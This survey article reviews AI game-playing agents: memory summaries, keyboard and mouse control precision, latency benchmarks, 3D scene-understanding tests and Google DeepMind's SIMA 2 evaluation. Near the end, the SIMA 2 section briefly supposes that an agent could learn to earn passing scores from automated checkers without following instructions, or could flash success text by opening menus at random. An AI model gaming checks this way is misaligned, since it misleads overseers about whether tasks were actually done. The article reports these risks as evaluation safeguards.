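A note about the agent's own position also goes out of date quickly. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that keeps notes in files that remain available when its context resets between sessions. Instructions in one of these files tell it not to record its position, because the position will be out of date by the time the agent reads the note. After a reset, the agent receives its general knowledge in full but only a one-line summary of each past episode.

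A summary can also leave out failed attempts. If it includes only the goal of finding a way up a cliff, the agent may try the left side again after slipping from it three times. But keeping every failed action in memory is risky too. Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors made further errors more likely. A short note that the left side is too steep would preserve the useful information without the long series of mistakes.

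A summary can also record a step as finished when it isn't. The Seed team examined the 593 thoughts that Lumine wrote during the first act and found errors in 8.8% of them. The most common error was misdescribing the scene or the character's condition, and the next was treating a step as finished too early. Once the frames have left the agent's memory, a false thought may be the only record of what happened. The risk is greater because each new thought replaces the instruction the agent was following, including the original order to complete the storyline.

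More history also made the thoughts more accurate. The version of Lumine that saw a single frame wrote 708 thoughts during the same mission, and 14.0% of them contained errors. Developers who shorten the frame history to save time may therefore make the agent's thoughts less accurate.

Checking the screen again can catch some of these errors. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026), a paper on agents that operate apps through their screens, includes a prompt that allows the agent to report a task as complete only after it has verified the result on the screen. This works when the evidence is still visible, but the screen may not show, for example, whether an agent has already searched a house.

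### Folding history on a phone

*MemGUI-Agent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly measures what better summaries can achieve on Android tasks in which an agent has to carry facts, such as a price, from one app to another. Many phone agents add a note to the context after every step. The notes pile up, and exact facts can get buried or lose detail when paraphrased.

MemGUI-Agent divides its context into a condensed history of actions, a list of exact facts from the screen, and a detailed record of the latest step. From the second step onward, the model "folds" part of the history by replacing one or more entries with a summary. It can also add, correct or delete items in the list of facts. Each item contains the complete value, such as a full phone number, so the agent does not have to reconstruct it from a summary.

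On 128 tasks, this method raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a large open model, from 24.2% to 37.5% on the first attempt and from 46.9% to 62.5% within three attempts. The researchers did not retrain the model, so the gain came from how it managed its context and described its steps.

A shorter context does not seem to explain the improvement. Even at step 150, folding saved only about 1,500 tokens. First-attempt success also rose most on tasks of up to 20 steps, from 18.8% to 41.7%, compared with a rise from 26.3% to 34.2% on tasks of more than 40 steps. The quality of the notes probably mattered more than their length. MemGUI-Agent has to describe each screen and state the purpose of each action, and Liu and colleagues found that folding and storing facts were not enough without these descriptions.

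The method made weaker models worse when they had no training in it. On a set of 40 tasks, the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 12.5% to 7.5%. After training on 2,956 successful runs by the larger model, it succeeded on 23.4% of the full 128 tasks, compared with 9.4% for the original model with ordinary notes. The training also gave it practice at phone tasks, so folding may not account for the whole difference.

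Keeping exact facts also takes time. At each step, MemGUI-Agent can either operate the phone or edit its list of facts, so writing down a price takes a step. A shopping app usually waits, but in a real-time game the same pause could give an enemy time to attack.

### Information that is present but unused

A larger context window helps only if the agent fails because the information it needs has dropped out of its context. An agent can also fail to use information that is still there. Lumine, for example, approached the wrong character even though the correct name was in plain view. In another case, it defeated two of the three enemies it had been told to defeat and then wandered off.

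The Seed team also found that a longer history did not help when it tested general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team gave these models at most five recent steps because this produced the best results. The size of the context window can't explain this, because the models' windows could hold far more than a few screenshots. Neither can a time limit, because the game paused while the models computed.

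The text experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Zhao separate the two problems more clearly, because the models had all the information they needed in the context and still became less accurate as the context grew. Neither study involved images or real-time control, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a 3D game.

A developer can test this for a particular agent by saving the exact context from just before a failure. If the needed fact is missing, the developer can put it back and run the step again. If the fact is already there, the developer can repeat it next to the current frame. If the agent then does better, it had the information but did not use it, and a larger window would probably not help. It could make the problem worse by adding more material around the fact.

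## How key presses and mouse movements are produced, and where precision is lost

An agent that keeps track of its goal and recent actions still has to turn each decision into specific key presses and mouse movements. The format its developers choose for these inputs limits how precisely the agent can act.

### Choosing an input format

In agents for desktop software, the model usually outputs the screen coordinates of a target, such as a button, and a program moves the pointer straight there and clicks. *Lumine* argues that this method fails in 3D games where the mouse turns the camera. There is no pointer to place on the target, so the agent has to give a relative mouse movement, as SIMA 2 does. How far a given movement turns the camera depends on the game's sensitivity setting. The path of the mouse can also matter, for example when a player has to draw a shape.

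A desktop agent usually only needs to press a key or type some text, but in a game, tapping a key and holding it can trigger different actions. The agent's action format therefore has to show how long each key is held, either by giving each key a duration or by listing the keys that are down in each of a series of short time slots.

Lumine responds to each frame with one line of text that covers the next 200 milliseconds. The line begins with a mouse displacement, in whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and a number of scroll steps. Six time slots of 33 milliseconds follow, each listing up to four keys or mouse buttons. A key stays down until a slot omits it. In one example, the agent turns the camera 92 units to the right while dashing towards a treasure chest for three slots, then holds the key that opens the chest for the other three.

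Lumine can therefore change its keys 30 times a second, although it sees only 5 frames a second. Its developers chose such short slots because players in their recordings sometimes released a key and pressed it again within about 40 milliseconds. The software spreads each action chunk's single mouse displacement smoothly over the whole 200 milliseconds, so the camera can't reverse direction within a chunk.

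### Four ways to miss a target

A simple aiming example shows how much precision a game can demand. In the pinhole-camera model, which describes how a 3D scene projects onto a flat image, an object's width on the screen is

width in pixels = focal length × real width / distance

The focal length, measured in pixels, is half the image height divided by the tangent of half the vertical viewing angle. For a 960 × 540 image with a 70-degree vertical view, that is 270/tan(35°), or about 386 pixels. A block one metre wide and 20 metres away is therefore about 19 pixels wide. An agent that aims at its centre can be off by about 10 pixels, or half a metre, to either side and still hit the block.

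An agent can miss a block if it misjudges the block's position by just over 1% of the image's width. It also has to convert the block's distance from the centre, in pixels, into a turning angle, and the scale changes across the image. One degree covers about 6.7 pixels near the centre but more towards the edges. A block 300 pixels from the centre is 38 degrees away, but an agent that used the central scale would turn 45 degrees.

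**Rounding to fixed steps.** Suppose the smallest mouse step turns the camera by 5 degrees. The closest available aim can then be off by as much as 2.5 degrees, or almost 0.9 metres at the block's distance. Guaranteeing a hit would require steps of about 2.9 degrees or less. *ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gamepad agent for Grand Theft Auto V with a similar limit. Its output format rounds stick positions to whole numbers from −9 to +9 and replaces values between −2 and +2 with zero, which removes the gentlest steering corrections.

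An agent sees no new frames while it carries out a chunk of actions, so it can't correct a mistake partway through. If it turns at 90 degrees a second and holds the turn a tenth of a second too long, it ends up 9 degrees off, or more than 3 metres to one side of the block.

A target moving sideways at 4 metres a second shifts 0.8 metres during a 200-millisecond delay, so a perfect shot at its old position misses. During a 14-second delay, it moves 56 metres. Half the image covers only about 25 metres at the target's distance, so the target has left the screen.

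An agent can often correct the first three errors by making a small movement, looking again and adjusting. But each extra look requires another decision from the model, which takes time, so correcting an imprecise aim in a real-time game can make the agent act too late.

Developers can compensate for a short, predictable delay. Lu and colleagues trained ZETA on frames paired with the inputs a human player made 200 to 400 milliseconds later, so the agent learns to choose inputs for the moment when they will take effect. This would not help much with a delay of 14 seconds, because an opponent can change direction many times before the shot.

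### Slow decisions and wrong inputs

A missed shot looks the same whether the agent decided too slowly or aimed badly. Pausing the game during each decision helps separate the two causes, because delay can't explain the errors that remain. Three late-2026 benchmarks of fast gameplay provide evidence on both.

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five general models in a shooting game set in small 3D arenas. Characters collect coins, avoid gun turrets and, on some levels, fight each other. The models received a first-person image and a text description of the game state, including the exact positions of coins and turrets, so they had privileged state. At each step they could turn left, turn right or not turn. The researchers ran the same levels with the game either waiting for each decision or advancing every 250 or 40 milliseconds.

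The main problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five, was slow decisions, with a median response time of 3.2 seconds. On the single-character level, where the score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on coins, it scored 0.93 when the game waited, 0.22 with 250-millisecond steps and 0.16 with 40-millisecond steps. Across all levels, the share of its shots that hit fell from 82% to 61% and then 23%.

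The smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, was by contrast fast enough but chose the wrong inputs. Its median response time was 65 milliseconds, but it scored only 0.06 on the same level even when the game waited for it, and none of its shots hit. A simple scripted bot with the same turning controls scored 0.37 at every clock setting, while random inputs scored zero.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of delay by adding waiting time to Qwen 3.5 27B, a mid-sized open model, and changing nothing else. An extra three seconds reduced its average score from 0.33 to 0.12 and its shooting accuracy from 27% to 7%. Some of this loss probably came from standing still rather than from outdated aim, because each action in ROAR lasts one clock step and the character then does nothing until the next action arrives. With the extra delay, the model supplied a new action on only 8% of steps, compared with 74% without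 it. Letting the model hold a key for longer might have reduced the loss.

How much delay hurts performance also depends on the game. In a separate test, Gemini's success rate on a cooperative cooking task was 55% both with and without a running clock.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, give models finer controls. The team rebuilt parts of the missions in Grand Theft Auto V as 103 tasks in a browser-based 3D city and added 47 aiming tasks that use images from the original game. A model specifies relative mouse movements and a duration of up to one second for each key. The game normally pauses while the model decides. The best of six models, GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness, completed 70.9% of the 150 tasks, compared with an average of 89.8% for three experienced players. The gap was much wider on some kinds of task:

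| Task | GPT-6 Astra, game paused for decisions | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a destination | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Driving to a destination | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Intercepting a moving target | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Evading pursuers | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| Flying and landing | 8.3% | 45.8% |

The game paused while the models decided what to do, so slow decisions can't explain these differences. Chen and colleagues examined 900 attempts by the six models and classified the first error in 565 of them. In 63.2% of those 565, the first error was choosing the wrong direction, size or duration for an input, or failing to adjust as the model's own motion or the target changed. Weaker models often saw a turn on the map but steered too late or for too long. In one flight, a GPT model reached the runway but corrected a rapid descent too late and crashed.

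After its first error, GPT-6 Astra was making progress again within ten decisions in 65.7% of cases, compared with about 22% to 26% for the four weakest models.

Limiting the length of key presses reduces how long an agent acts without looking at the screen. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 66.3% of the 3D tasks with a half-second limit, 62.1% with a one-second limit and 60.5% with a two-second limit. These differences are small, but shorter actions helped most in following and interception, where the target keeps moving. With the two-second limit, the model made two-thirds of its actions longer than one second, although it could have chosen shorter ones. The half-second limit nearly doubled the number of decisions per task.

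When Chen and colleagues stopped pausing the game during decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. Each decision took about 14 seconds of game time on average, the same delay as in the aiming example. The model failed every following, interception and evasion task but still completed every walking and indoor task. In GTAGym, wrong inputs therefore limit the models while the game is paused, and slow decisions cause further failures when it runs continuously.

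*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) uses the commercial game League of Legends, a battle game seen from above. Players move a visible pointer and click where their character should go, so the jump-and-click scheme works. The game never pauses, and the benchmark's 36 tasks, such as buying a particular item or killing an opponent, last 5 to 20 minutes each. Yu tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 324 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 25.0%. Two experienced players confirmed that all 36 tasks were possible under the same conditions.

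Of the 40 successful runs, 38 were on tasks that involved gathering resources or developing the character, such as buying an item, reaching a level or learning an ability. The models failed all 45 checks that required a personal kill, even though the opposing characters were computer-controlled and set to beginner difficulty.

Some runs failed because of slow decisions. In one, GPT-6 Astra saw its character fighting a group of monsters and took almost 145 seconds to respond. During that time, the character killed one of the monsters and then died. The agent then clicked, and the next recorded frame shows an inactivity warning at the point it had chosen. Most requests were much faster. GPT-6 Astra's average response time rose from 7.5 seconds at low reasoning effort to 16.7 seconds at high effort, while its success rate fell from 25.0% to 16.7%.

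Wrong inputs caused other failures. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 2.8 seconds per response at low effort and acted about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra, but it completed only 5.6% of the tasks. In a recorded comparison, it repeatedly clicked the wrong coordinates and spent many turns stuck in the shop menu. Yu did not run the tasks with the game paused, so it is unclear how much each problem contributed.

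### Letting a program act between decisions

A harness can reduce the effect of slow decisions by letting the model write instructions for a faster program to carry out. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that gives a general model three ways to act. The model can send a single input, or write a macro, which is a fixed list of inputs that runs without checking the screen. It can also write a controller, a short Python program that reads the screen and keeps choosing inputs for up to two minutes. The harness returns control to the model when the program ends, signals that it needs help or runs out of time, or when the screen changes unexpectedly.

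In the spaceship game Praxis Fighter X, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a controller that found its ship and nearby bullets by their colours, moved away from the bullets and kept firing. Each step of the controller took about 0.4 seconds, while a typical call to the model took about 6 seconds. After three losses, the controller helped the agent win.

Zhao and colleagues compared AutoPILOT with VISTA, an earlier harness that sends at most one input per model call. They used 120 browser games, including 40 "hostile" games in which an idle player loses health, a life or the whole attempt. Each run allowed up to 100 model calls and restarted the game after a loss. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's success rates:

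| | VISTA | AutoPILOT |
|---|---|---|
| All games, clock running | 38.3% | 68.6% |
| Hostile games, clock running | 16.7% | 62.5% |
| All games, clock paused | 56.1% | 73.1% |

AutoPILOT also led with the clock paused, so avoiding delay was not its only advantage. VISTA needed a model call for every input and often used up its limit of 100 calls. Tripling that limit raised its real-time success rate from 37.5% to 55.0% on one set of runs, still well below AutoPILOT's 69.2% with the original limit. Most of AutoPILOT's gain came from its ability to run programs. It won only 22.5% of the hostile games without macros and controllers, and 50.8% with macros alone.

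AutoPILOT still needs practice at each game. Without restarts, it won 11.7% of the hostile games, slightly more than VISTA's 8.3%. With up to 20 restarts, its success rate rose to 54.2%, while VISTA's rose to 15.8%. Restarts let the model observe a failure, revise its program and try again with little penalty, which would not be possible in a game where character death is permanent. AutoPILOT also lost all three of its runs in nine of the 40 hostile games.

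The tests covered only browser games, and some of the controllers' methods may not transfer to large 3D worlds. A program can recognise bullets by colour when they are bright red on a dark background, but finding an animal among trees is harder because light, distance and viewing angle all change its appearance.

### Training on generated games

Training can help a model choose better actions without slowing it down. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 4 E4B on ROAR's single-character level. Its score with 250-millisecond steps rose from zero to 0.14, still less than half the scripted bot's score, and its response time hardly changed.

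Recording people to provide examples is expensive. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids new recordings by having a coding agent write a game for each skill, such as hitting a moving target, along with a program that checks for success and a scripted teacher that plays it. The teacher reads exact positions from inside the game but acts only through the keyboard and mouse. Some tasks share a scene but have different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones, so a player can't succeed by ignoring the instruction.

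Script2Play is a model with 4 billion parameters that sees only the screen and the instruction. It was trained on the 150.3 hours of Minecraft and Roblox play that remained after unsuccessful runs were discarded. For every 200 milliseconds, it outputs one mouse displacement and four 50-millisecond key slots, a format similar to Lumine's.

On OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tasks, Script2Play succeeded 69.6% of the time. The best earlier model trained on gameplay reached 64.5% after about 22,000 hours of play. But two general models did better overall. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 82.7% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 74.3%. Script2Play did better than Gemini in combat (78.6% to 71.4%) but much worse in menus (66.4% to 96.0%).

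The training also transferred to games built on other engines. Script2Play averaged 0.640 out of 1 on five 3D games in the OmniGameArena benchmark, while the best general model in that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.473. The clock stopped during each decision, so we can learn little from this result about the effects of delay. In the shooting game Doom, Script2Play's average reward was 12.92, compared with 14.54 for a larger model trained on far more gameplay.

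Script2Play receives only the current frame. A single frame can show where a target is but usually not how fast it is moving, which makes it hard to aim ahead of the target. Script2Play also has no record of its last mouse movement, whereas Lumine used a record of its own to compensate for latency.

Chen and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with rewards on 50 generated walking routes. Its success rate rose from 54.2% to 72.9% on GTAGym's own walking tasks, and from 15% to 23% on 100 tasks in the original Grand Theft Auto V. Much of the improvement came from trying something else when an action had no effect, such as when an obstacle blocked the way. Training did not improve the skills that depend most on precise control. Driving stayed at 3.3%, flying and interception stayed at zero, and shooting accuracy fell from 73.6% to 68.1%.

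## Tests of 3D scene understanding

An agent with accurate control can still fall into a gap if it misjudges the gap's width. To study such errors separately from control, researchers show a model pictures or a video of a place and ask questions about it. The model doesn't have to press any keys, and nothing changes while it thinks, so slow or clumsy control can't explain a wrong answer.

### What an agent must work out from flat images

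A frame records colours but no depths, so the agent has to estimate how far away things are and work out which object is in front when two overlap. It also has to distinguish its own movement from the movement of objects. If the whole picture slides left, the camera has probably turned right, but if only a deer slides left, the deer has moved. The agent also has to keep track of objects outside the picture, because their direction changes as it turns. For example, a chest to its left is directly behind it after a quarter turn to the right. To walk back to the chest by a different route, the agent has to combine many views into a map.

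A single image isn't enough to determine both an object's size and its distance. The block in the aiming example, one metre wide and 20 metres away, covers about 19 pixels, and so does a block two metres wide and 40 metres away.

Knowing an object's usual size can settle the question. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drinks can, which is about 12 centimetres tall and so gives a scale for the things around it. Usual sizes are less reliable in a game where a mushroom may be as tall as a house.

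Movement also helps the agent judge distance. If the agent steps one metre sideways, a stationary object 20 metres away shifts by about 19 pixels, and one 40 metres away by about 10. But the agent has to know how far it stepped, because doubling every size, every distance and the step itself would produce exactly the same pictures.

### OpenEQA

The introduction to *SIMA 2* cites two benchmarks, OpenEQA and VSI-Bench, as evidence that models trained on static internet data perform poorly in embodied settings. The SIMA Team compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess has been easier for machines than clearing a dinner table.

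*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,636 questions about more than 180 real indoor spaces. People wrote the questions after watching a recorded tour of each place, and two others checked every question. Some questions concern an object's colour or whether a door is open. Others require spatial reasoning, such as which way someone on the couch should turn to find the kitchen. A language model graded the free-text answers, and its grades matched human judgement almost as closely as human graders matched one another.

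On Meta's OpenEQA benchmark, people scored 86.8%. The best model, GPT-4V, scored 49.6% on a subset of 500 questions, using 50 frames from each tour. GPT-4 scored 33.5% without seeing any images, because general knowledge about homes was often enough for a good guess. On spatial questions, models that saw the frames often did no better than models that didn't. In its announcement of the benchmark, *OpenEQA* (2024), Meta called the models of the time nearly "blind" on such questions.

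Scores have risen since then. *R4* (2025) describes a system that stores its observations in a searchable map, organised by place and time. The system outperformed earlier ones in all seven of OpenEQA's categories but still trailed people. It scored 69.8% on functional reasoning (such as how to cool down a room) and 72.4% on world knowledge. People also outscored models on six newer sets of questions in *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), averaging 85.9 against 57.7 for GPT-5.5 and 56.6 for Claude Opus 4.7.

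### VSI-Bench and its successors

Yang and colleagues' VSI-Bench has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. A model may have to count the chairs, estimate the distance between two objects, plan a route or recall which object appeared first. The score for a numerical answer is the fraction of ten error limits it meets, which range from 50% of the true value down to 5%. If two objects are 3 metres apart, an answer of 3.5 metres meets seven of the limits and scores 0.7.

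On a sample of 400 questions, people averaged 79%, about 33 points more than the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. People scored between 94% and 100% on questions about layout and order of appearance. The gap was much narrower on questions about sizes and distances, which people also find hard to estimate exactly.

Yang and colleagues asked Gemini to explain 163 of its wrong answers and sorted the errors by hand. They attributed about 71% to faulty spatial reasoning, rather than to failing to recognise an object or misunderstanding the question. In one video, the camera panned right from a bed to a window, and the model concluded that someone walking from the door to the bed would have to turn right to face the window. The correct direction was left. The 71% is a rough figure, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

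The team also had Gemini mark the objects' positions on a 10-by-10 grid. It got the distance between neighbouring objects right 64% of the time, but its accuracy fell sharply for objects further apart. It seemed to represent separate parts of the room without combining them into one map. Drawing the grid first raised its accuracy on relative-distance questions from 46% to 56%. Even with a correct, finer grid, it reached only 78%. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its average score across the benchmark.

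By October 2026, a specialised model had come close to the human score on VSI-Bench. *Render to Reason* (2026) reports 75.3 for a version of Qwen3-VL also trained to predict what a scene contains when viewed from a new position.

Flaws in the benchmark make such scores hard to interpret. Answering "2" to every counting question would score 62%. *SpatialDuet* (2026) uses a corrected version that keeps less than half of the original set, the 2,362 questions that a text-only model can't answer from such patterns.

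Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark in *ReVSI* after finding that some of the original answers gave wrong counts or sizes, and that some questions were about objects that did not appear in any frame the model received. They labelled 381 scenes by hand and prepared separate answers for models that see 16, 32 or 64 frames. In another test, they removed every frame containing a certain kind of object and then asked how many of those objects there were. People always gave the correct answer, zero.

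| Model | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | Correct when the object is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (general) | 60.5 | 60.9 | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 49.2 | 50.9 | 74.0% |
| Cambrian-S-7B (trained on spatial questions) | 67.5 | 49.1 | 1.1% |
| VLM3R-7B (trained on spatial questions) | 60.9 | 50.1 | 4.1% |

The specially trained models had partly learned what rooms usually contain. Even so, VLM3R-7B scored 19 points higher on ReVSI than the model it was built from, so its training had some real benefit. *Render to Reason* also found improvements on ReVSI in judging distance and direction, which are less likely to come from guessing based on typical rooms. Some models without special training guessed too. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, scored 65.0 when estimating object sizes from real videos and 50.3 when the videos were completely black.

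Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ReVSI score in the study. However, both it and GPT-5.2 are from 2025, so newer general models may do better.

Another benchmark, MindCube, tests whether a model can combine several views of the same scene. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports scores of 76.2 for a specialised model with 2 billion parameters and 57.7 for Kimi-K2.5, a much larger general model. However, Kimi-K2.5 scored 82.5 on one of the three question types, compared with 55.5 for the specialised model.

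### The same scene under different conditions

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of the kind of scenes where robots work. It compared their answers to the same questions before and after the photographs were edited to change the lighting, viewpoint or surface materials, add clutter, or hide part of an object. Similar changes can occur in a game, where a character may visit the same camp by day, at night and in a crowd.

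The average accuracy of the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, and that of the older Qwen3.5 models fell from 53.5% to 36.8%. The accuracy of two other model families hardly changed, but it was only 10% to 12% to begin with. A dark or cluttered picture contains less usable information, so people's accuracy would probably drop somewhat too.

Across the full benchmark of about 7,200 examples, clutter and hidden objects did the most harm when a model had to locate something. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2%, while the best open model scored 58.1%. But Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens, which may have disadvantaged models that reason at length. Correcting the image first, for example by brightening it, raised a small Qwen model's score from 43.2% to 49.0%.

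Similar changes also affect navigation. In an unfamiliar room, one agent in *LCLA* (2026) reached its goal 77.1% of the time under normal conditions and 64.6% in very low light. Its success rate fell to 65.4% when the camera was lowered by 20 centimetres, which is less than the view can drop when a player crouches in a game.

Viewpoint also affects goal verification. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether models could judge from an image how far a task had progressed, using a demonstration for comparison. Most did substantially worse when the demonstration showed the task from a different angle. GPT-5 ordered the stages just as well, but its progress estimates became less accurate.

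Image processing can cause errors even if the scene stays the same. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that models are especially sensitive to spatial distortions and resizing artifacts. Shrinking frames to fit more of them into memory may therefore cause errors beyond those caused by the loss of fine detail.

*Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) warns that a model may give the same answer from every viewpoint because it relies on its expectations about a scene and not on the images, so consistency alone doesn't show that it sees well. Tests with photographs also reveal little about how a model handles the range of art styles in games, although SIMA 2's developers tried their agent in generated photorealistic worlds as well as in games.

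### A general agent in four vision competitions

In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested whether an agent for ordinary desktop software could also work in 3D scenes. They entered four competitions at workshops of the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision. For each, they built a program that displayed the scene and had controls for actions such as moving the camera or selecting an object. The same agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, operated all four programs with the same general instructions.

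| Competition and task | Place | Agent's score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D: select the part of a 3D scan needed for an action, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.88 | 21.45 |
| MeViSv2-Text: mark the objects in a video that match a description | 2nd | 86.72 | 90.81 |
| DialNav: find a destination by talking to a guide | 3rd | 65.26 | not given |
| VLNVerse: reach a destination described in words | 6th | 87.30 | 90.70 |

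OpenSUN3D is scored by average precision, which counts a selection only if it overlaps enough with the correct region. The agent's lead grew from about 4 points to 10 under a looser standard of overlap. The agent came first with a low score, which shows how hard it is to select a small part of a scanned room. In VLNVerse, the agent came sixth for reaching its destination, but only two of the other 73 entries followed the reference routes more closely. In MeViSv2-Text, it placed ahead of an entry that outlined objects more accurately, because it was better at recognising when nothing matched the description.

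Other models did some of the visual work for the agent. In OpenSUN3D, the agent clicked on a handle, and a specialised model inside the program worked out which points in the scan belonged to the handle. Another model, trained on the dataset the competition was based on, suggested possible regions. The program showed each candidate from four viewpoints, so the agent didn't have to infer its shape from one image. In MeViSv2-Text, the segmentation model SAM 3 outlined the selected objects and followed them through the video. In DialNav, the guide was a separate model that knew the destination. The results show that a general agent can use such tools well enough to compete with specialised systems, but not how well it would do without them.

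Using a mouse and keyboard made little difference to the agent's scores. Aggarwal and Welleck also had the agent perform the same operations through text commands, and its scores with the two methods were within four points of each other on all four tasks. It scored slightly higher with the mouse and keyboard on two of them.

The scenes also changed only when the agent acted. It could send up to 16 inputs in a batch, but each operation finished before the next began, and the agent received a new screenshot after the batch. In VLNVerse, it could set the exact distance and angle of its movements, so it needed to estimate its own motion much less than an agent controlling a character running over rough ground. Aggarwal and Welleck name time as the main difference between using a computer and acting in the physical world.

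In a small experiment with faster control, they also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks for a pair of simulated robot arms. The model received a new camera image every second and took about 400 milliseconds to produce an action. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for π0.5, a specialised robot model. One image a second would still be too few for many video game fights.

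### From answering to acting

If a model can't tell which of two trees is nearer when it has plenty of time, faster control won't solve the problem. A good score is weaker evidence that the model can act successfully. Suppose it estimates that a 3.5-metre gap is 3 metres wide. That estimate would score 0.8 out of 1 on VSI-Bench, but a character that can jump only 3.2 metres would fall if the model relied on it to attempt the jump.

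Moving objects make distance harder to judge. When the agent steps one metre to the right, a deer 40 metres away should shift by about 10 pixels. If the deer moves one metre to the left at the same time, it shifts by about 19 pixels, as a stationary deer 20 metres away would. Furniture in a scanned room doesn't cause this confusion because it stays still.

A recorded tour also shows the model the relevant places, whereas an agent has to decide where to look. In a version of OpenEQA where the agent first explores the building, GPT-4V scored 41.8%, compared with 46.6% on recorded tours of the same buildings. This difference is within the margin of error, and the agent explored using a fixed method that did not depend on the question.

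*Embodied-BenchForge* compared answering and acting more broadly. Several smaller models answered questions moderately well but almost never completed a task. GPT-5.5 was far behind people on the six sets of questions, yet it completed 83.2% of 220 interactive tasks, compared with 97.7% for people. The scores aren't directly comparable because the questions and tasks were different, but an agent that can move has an advantage because it can walk closer and look again. LiveCraft tested more directly how much vision limits an agent, by replacing its screenshots with text while it played Minecraft.

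## Developers' tests of SIMA 2 on short tasks

*SIMA 2* reports tests of a complete agent, which has to see the screen, choose what to do and press the right keys. One score covers all three abilities, whereas questions about a recorded room test a model's vision separately from its control. Google DeepMind's developers ran the tests themselves in 2025, mostly on short tasks.

### How the developers trained the agent

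SIMA 2 learned to play in seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3, and in three research worlds.

Most of the training data came from recordings of people playing. To teach the agent which words go with which actions, the team collected instructions in two ways. In the first, a person played freely and described the recording afterwards. Such a description can misstate the player's goal. For example, someone who came across berries while looking for a cave might label the clip "gather berries". In the second, one person watched the game and gave instructions to another, who controlled the character. The instruction then came before the action, as it does when a user directs the agent. The team cut most of the recordings into short clips with one instruction each.

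Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of clips, and both had to fit what the player could see at that moment. Some of these clips showed the player correcting an error. Others included steps with no input, which taught the agent to stay still after finishing a task.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, each practice task combined a saved game state, an instruction and a program that could check the result. To create the tasks, the team placed people at random points in the games and asked them what a player could do from there. The team also ran the checking programs on old recordings to find moments when a player had completed something, and paired each moment with a nearby game state. They then removed any task that a person couldn't finish within a set time, which excluded long tasks as well as those that were too hard.

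### Scoring an attempt

In the research worlds, a program can read the true state of the game, such as whether a cube has left the ground. Commercial games rarely provide this information, so the team wrote programs that look for evidence on the screen. Most recognise text, such as a message naming an item the player has just picked up. Some check pixel colours or the agent's inputs.

Many results leave no such evidence, so for those the team had five people rate each video independently. If each rater were wrong about 10% of videos, and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. Real raters would do worse, because an unclear video can mislead all five.

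The team also made the tests stricter than those for the first SIMA. An agent that opens menus at random may briefly bring up the words that indicate success, so on suitable tasks the words had to stay on the screen for several seconds. On some tasks, the agent failed if it took too many actions after reaching the goal, because an agent that opens a map as instructed and then keeps pressing keys may not have recognised that it was finished.

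The team also added many more chained tasks, in which the agent receives a new instruction each time it completes the previous one. A chain counts as a success only if every part succeeds, so an agent with an 80% success rate on each independent part would complete about 33% of five-part chains.

In its announcement of *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind says it compared the two agents on the new tests, which also cover more environments and more complex instructions. These changes made the first SIMA's score lower than its original results would suggest.

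### Results in familiar games

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced players under the same time limits. Coinlive's *Google DeepMind Pushes Further Into Virtual Intelligence With SIMA 2* reports overall success rates of 65% for SIMA 2 and 31% for the first SIMA. TechCrunch's *Google’s SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act* also gives 31% for the first SIMA, and 71% for people. If these figures come from the same set of tasks, as the shared 31% suggests, SIMA 2 was about six percentage points behind people.

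The improvement was similar whether programs or people scored the tasks. This agreement is useful because the agent had practised on tasks scored by programs. It could have learned to get passing scores from the programs without following the instructions, but human raters would probably have noticed.

Every test started from a saved state that was not in the training data. The menus, maps and items were still familiar, so the results measure how well the agent handles new situations in games it knows.

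The human players knew the games too, because they had helped to record the training data. But the time limits lowered their scores, and they did better when the team removed the limits. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, so a player who took one second to start paying attention lost a third of the time. Players also struggled with delays in the testing system and with the fine control the games required. The close result therefore doesn't mean that SIMA 2 could do almost everything these players could do.

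The gap also depended on the skill. SIMA 2 did nearly as well as people at interacting with machines and characters, and at picking up and moving objects. It was further behind at gathering resources and in combat, a category that includes hunting.

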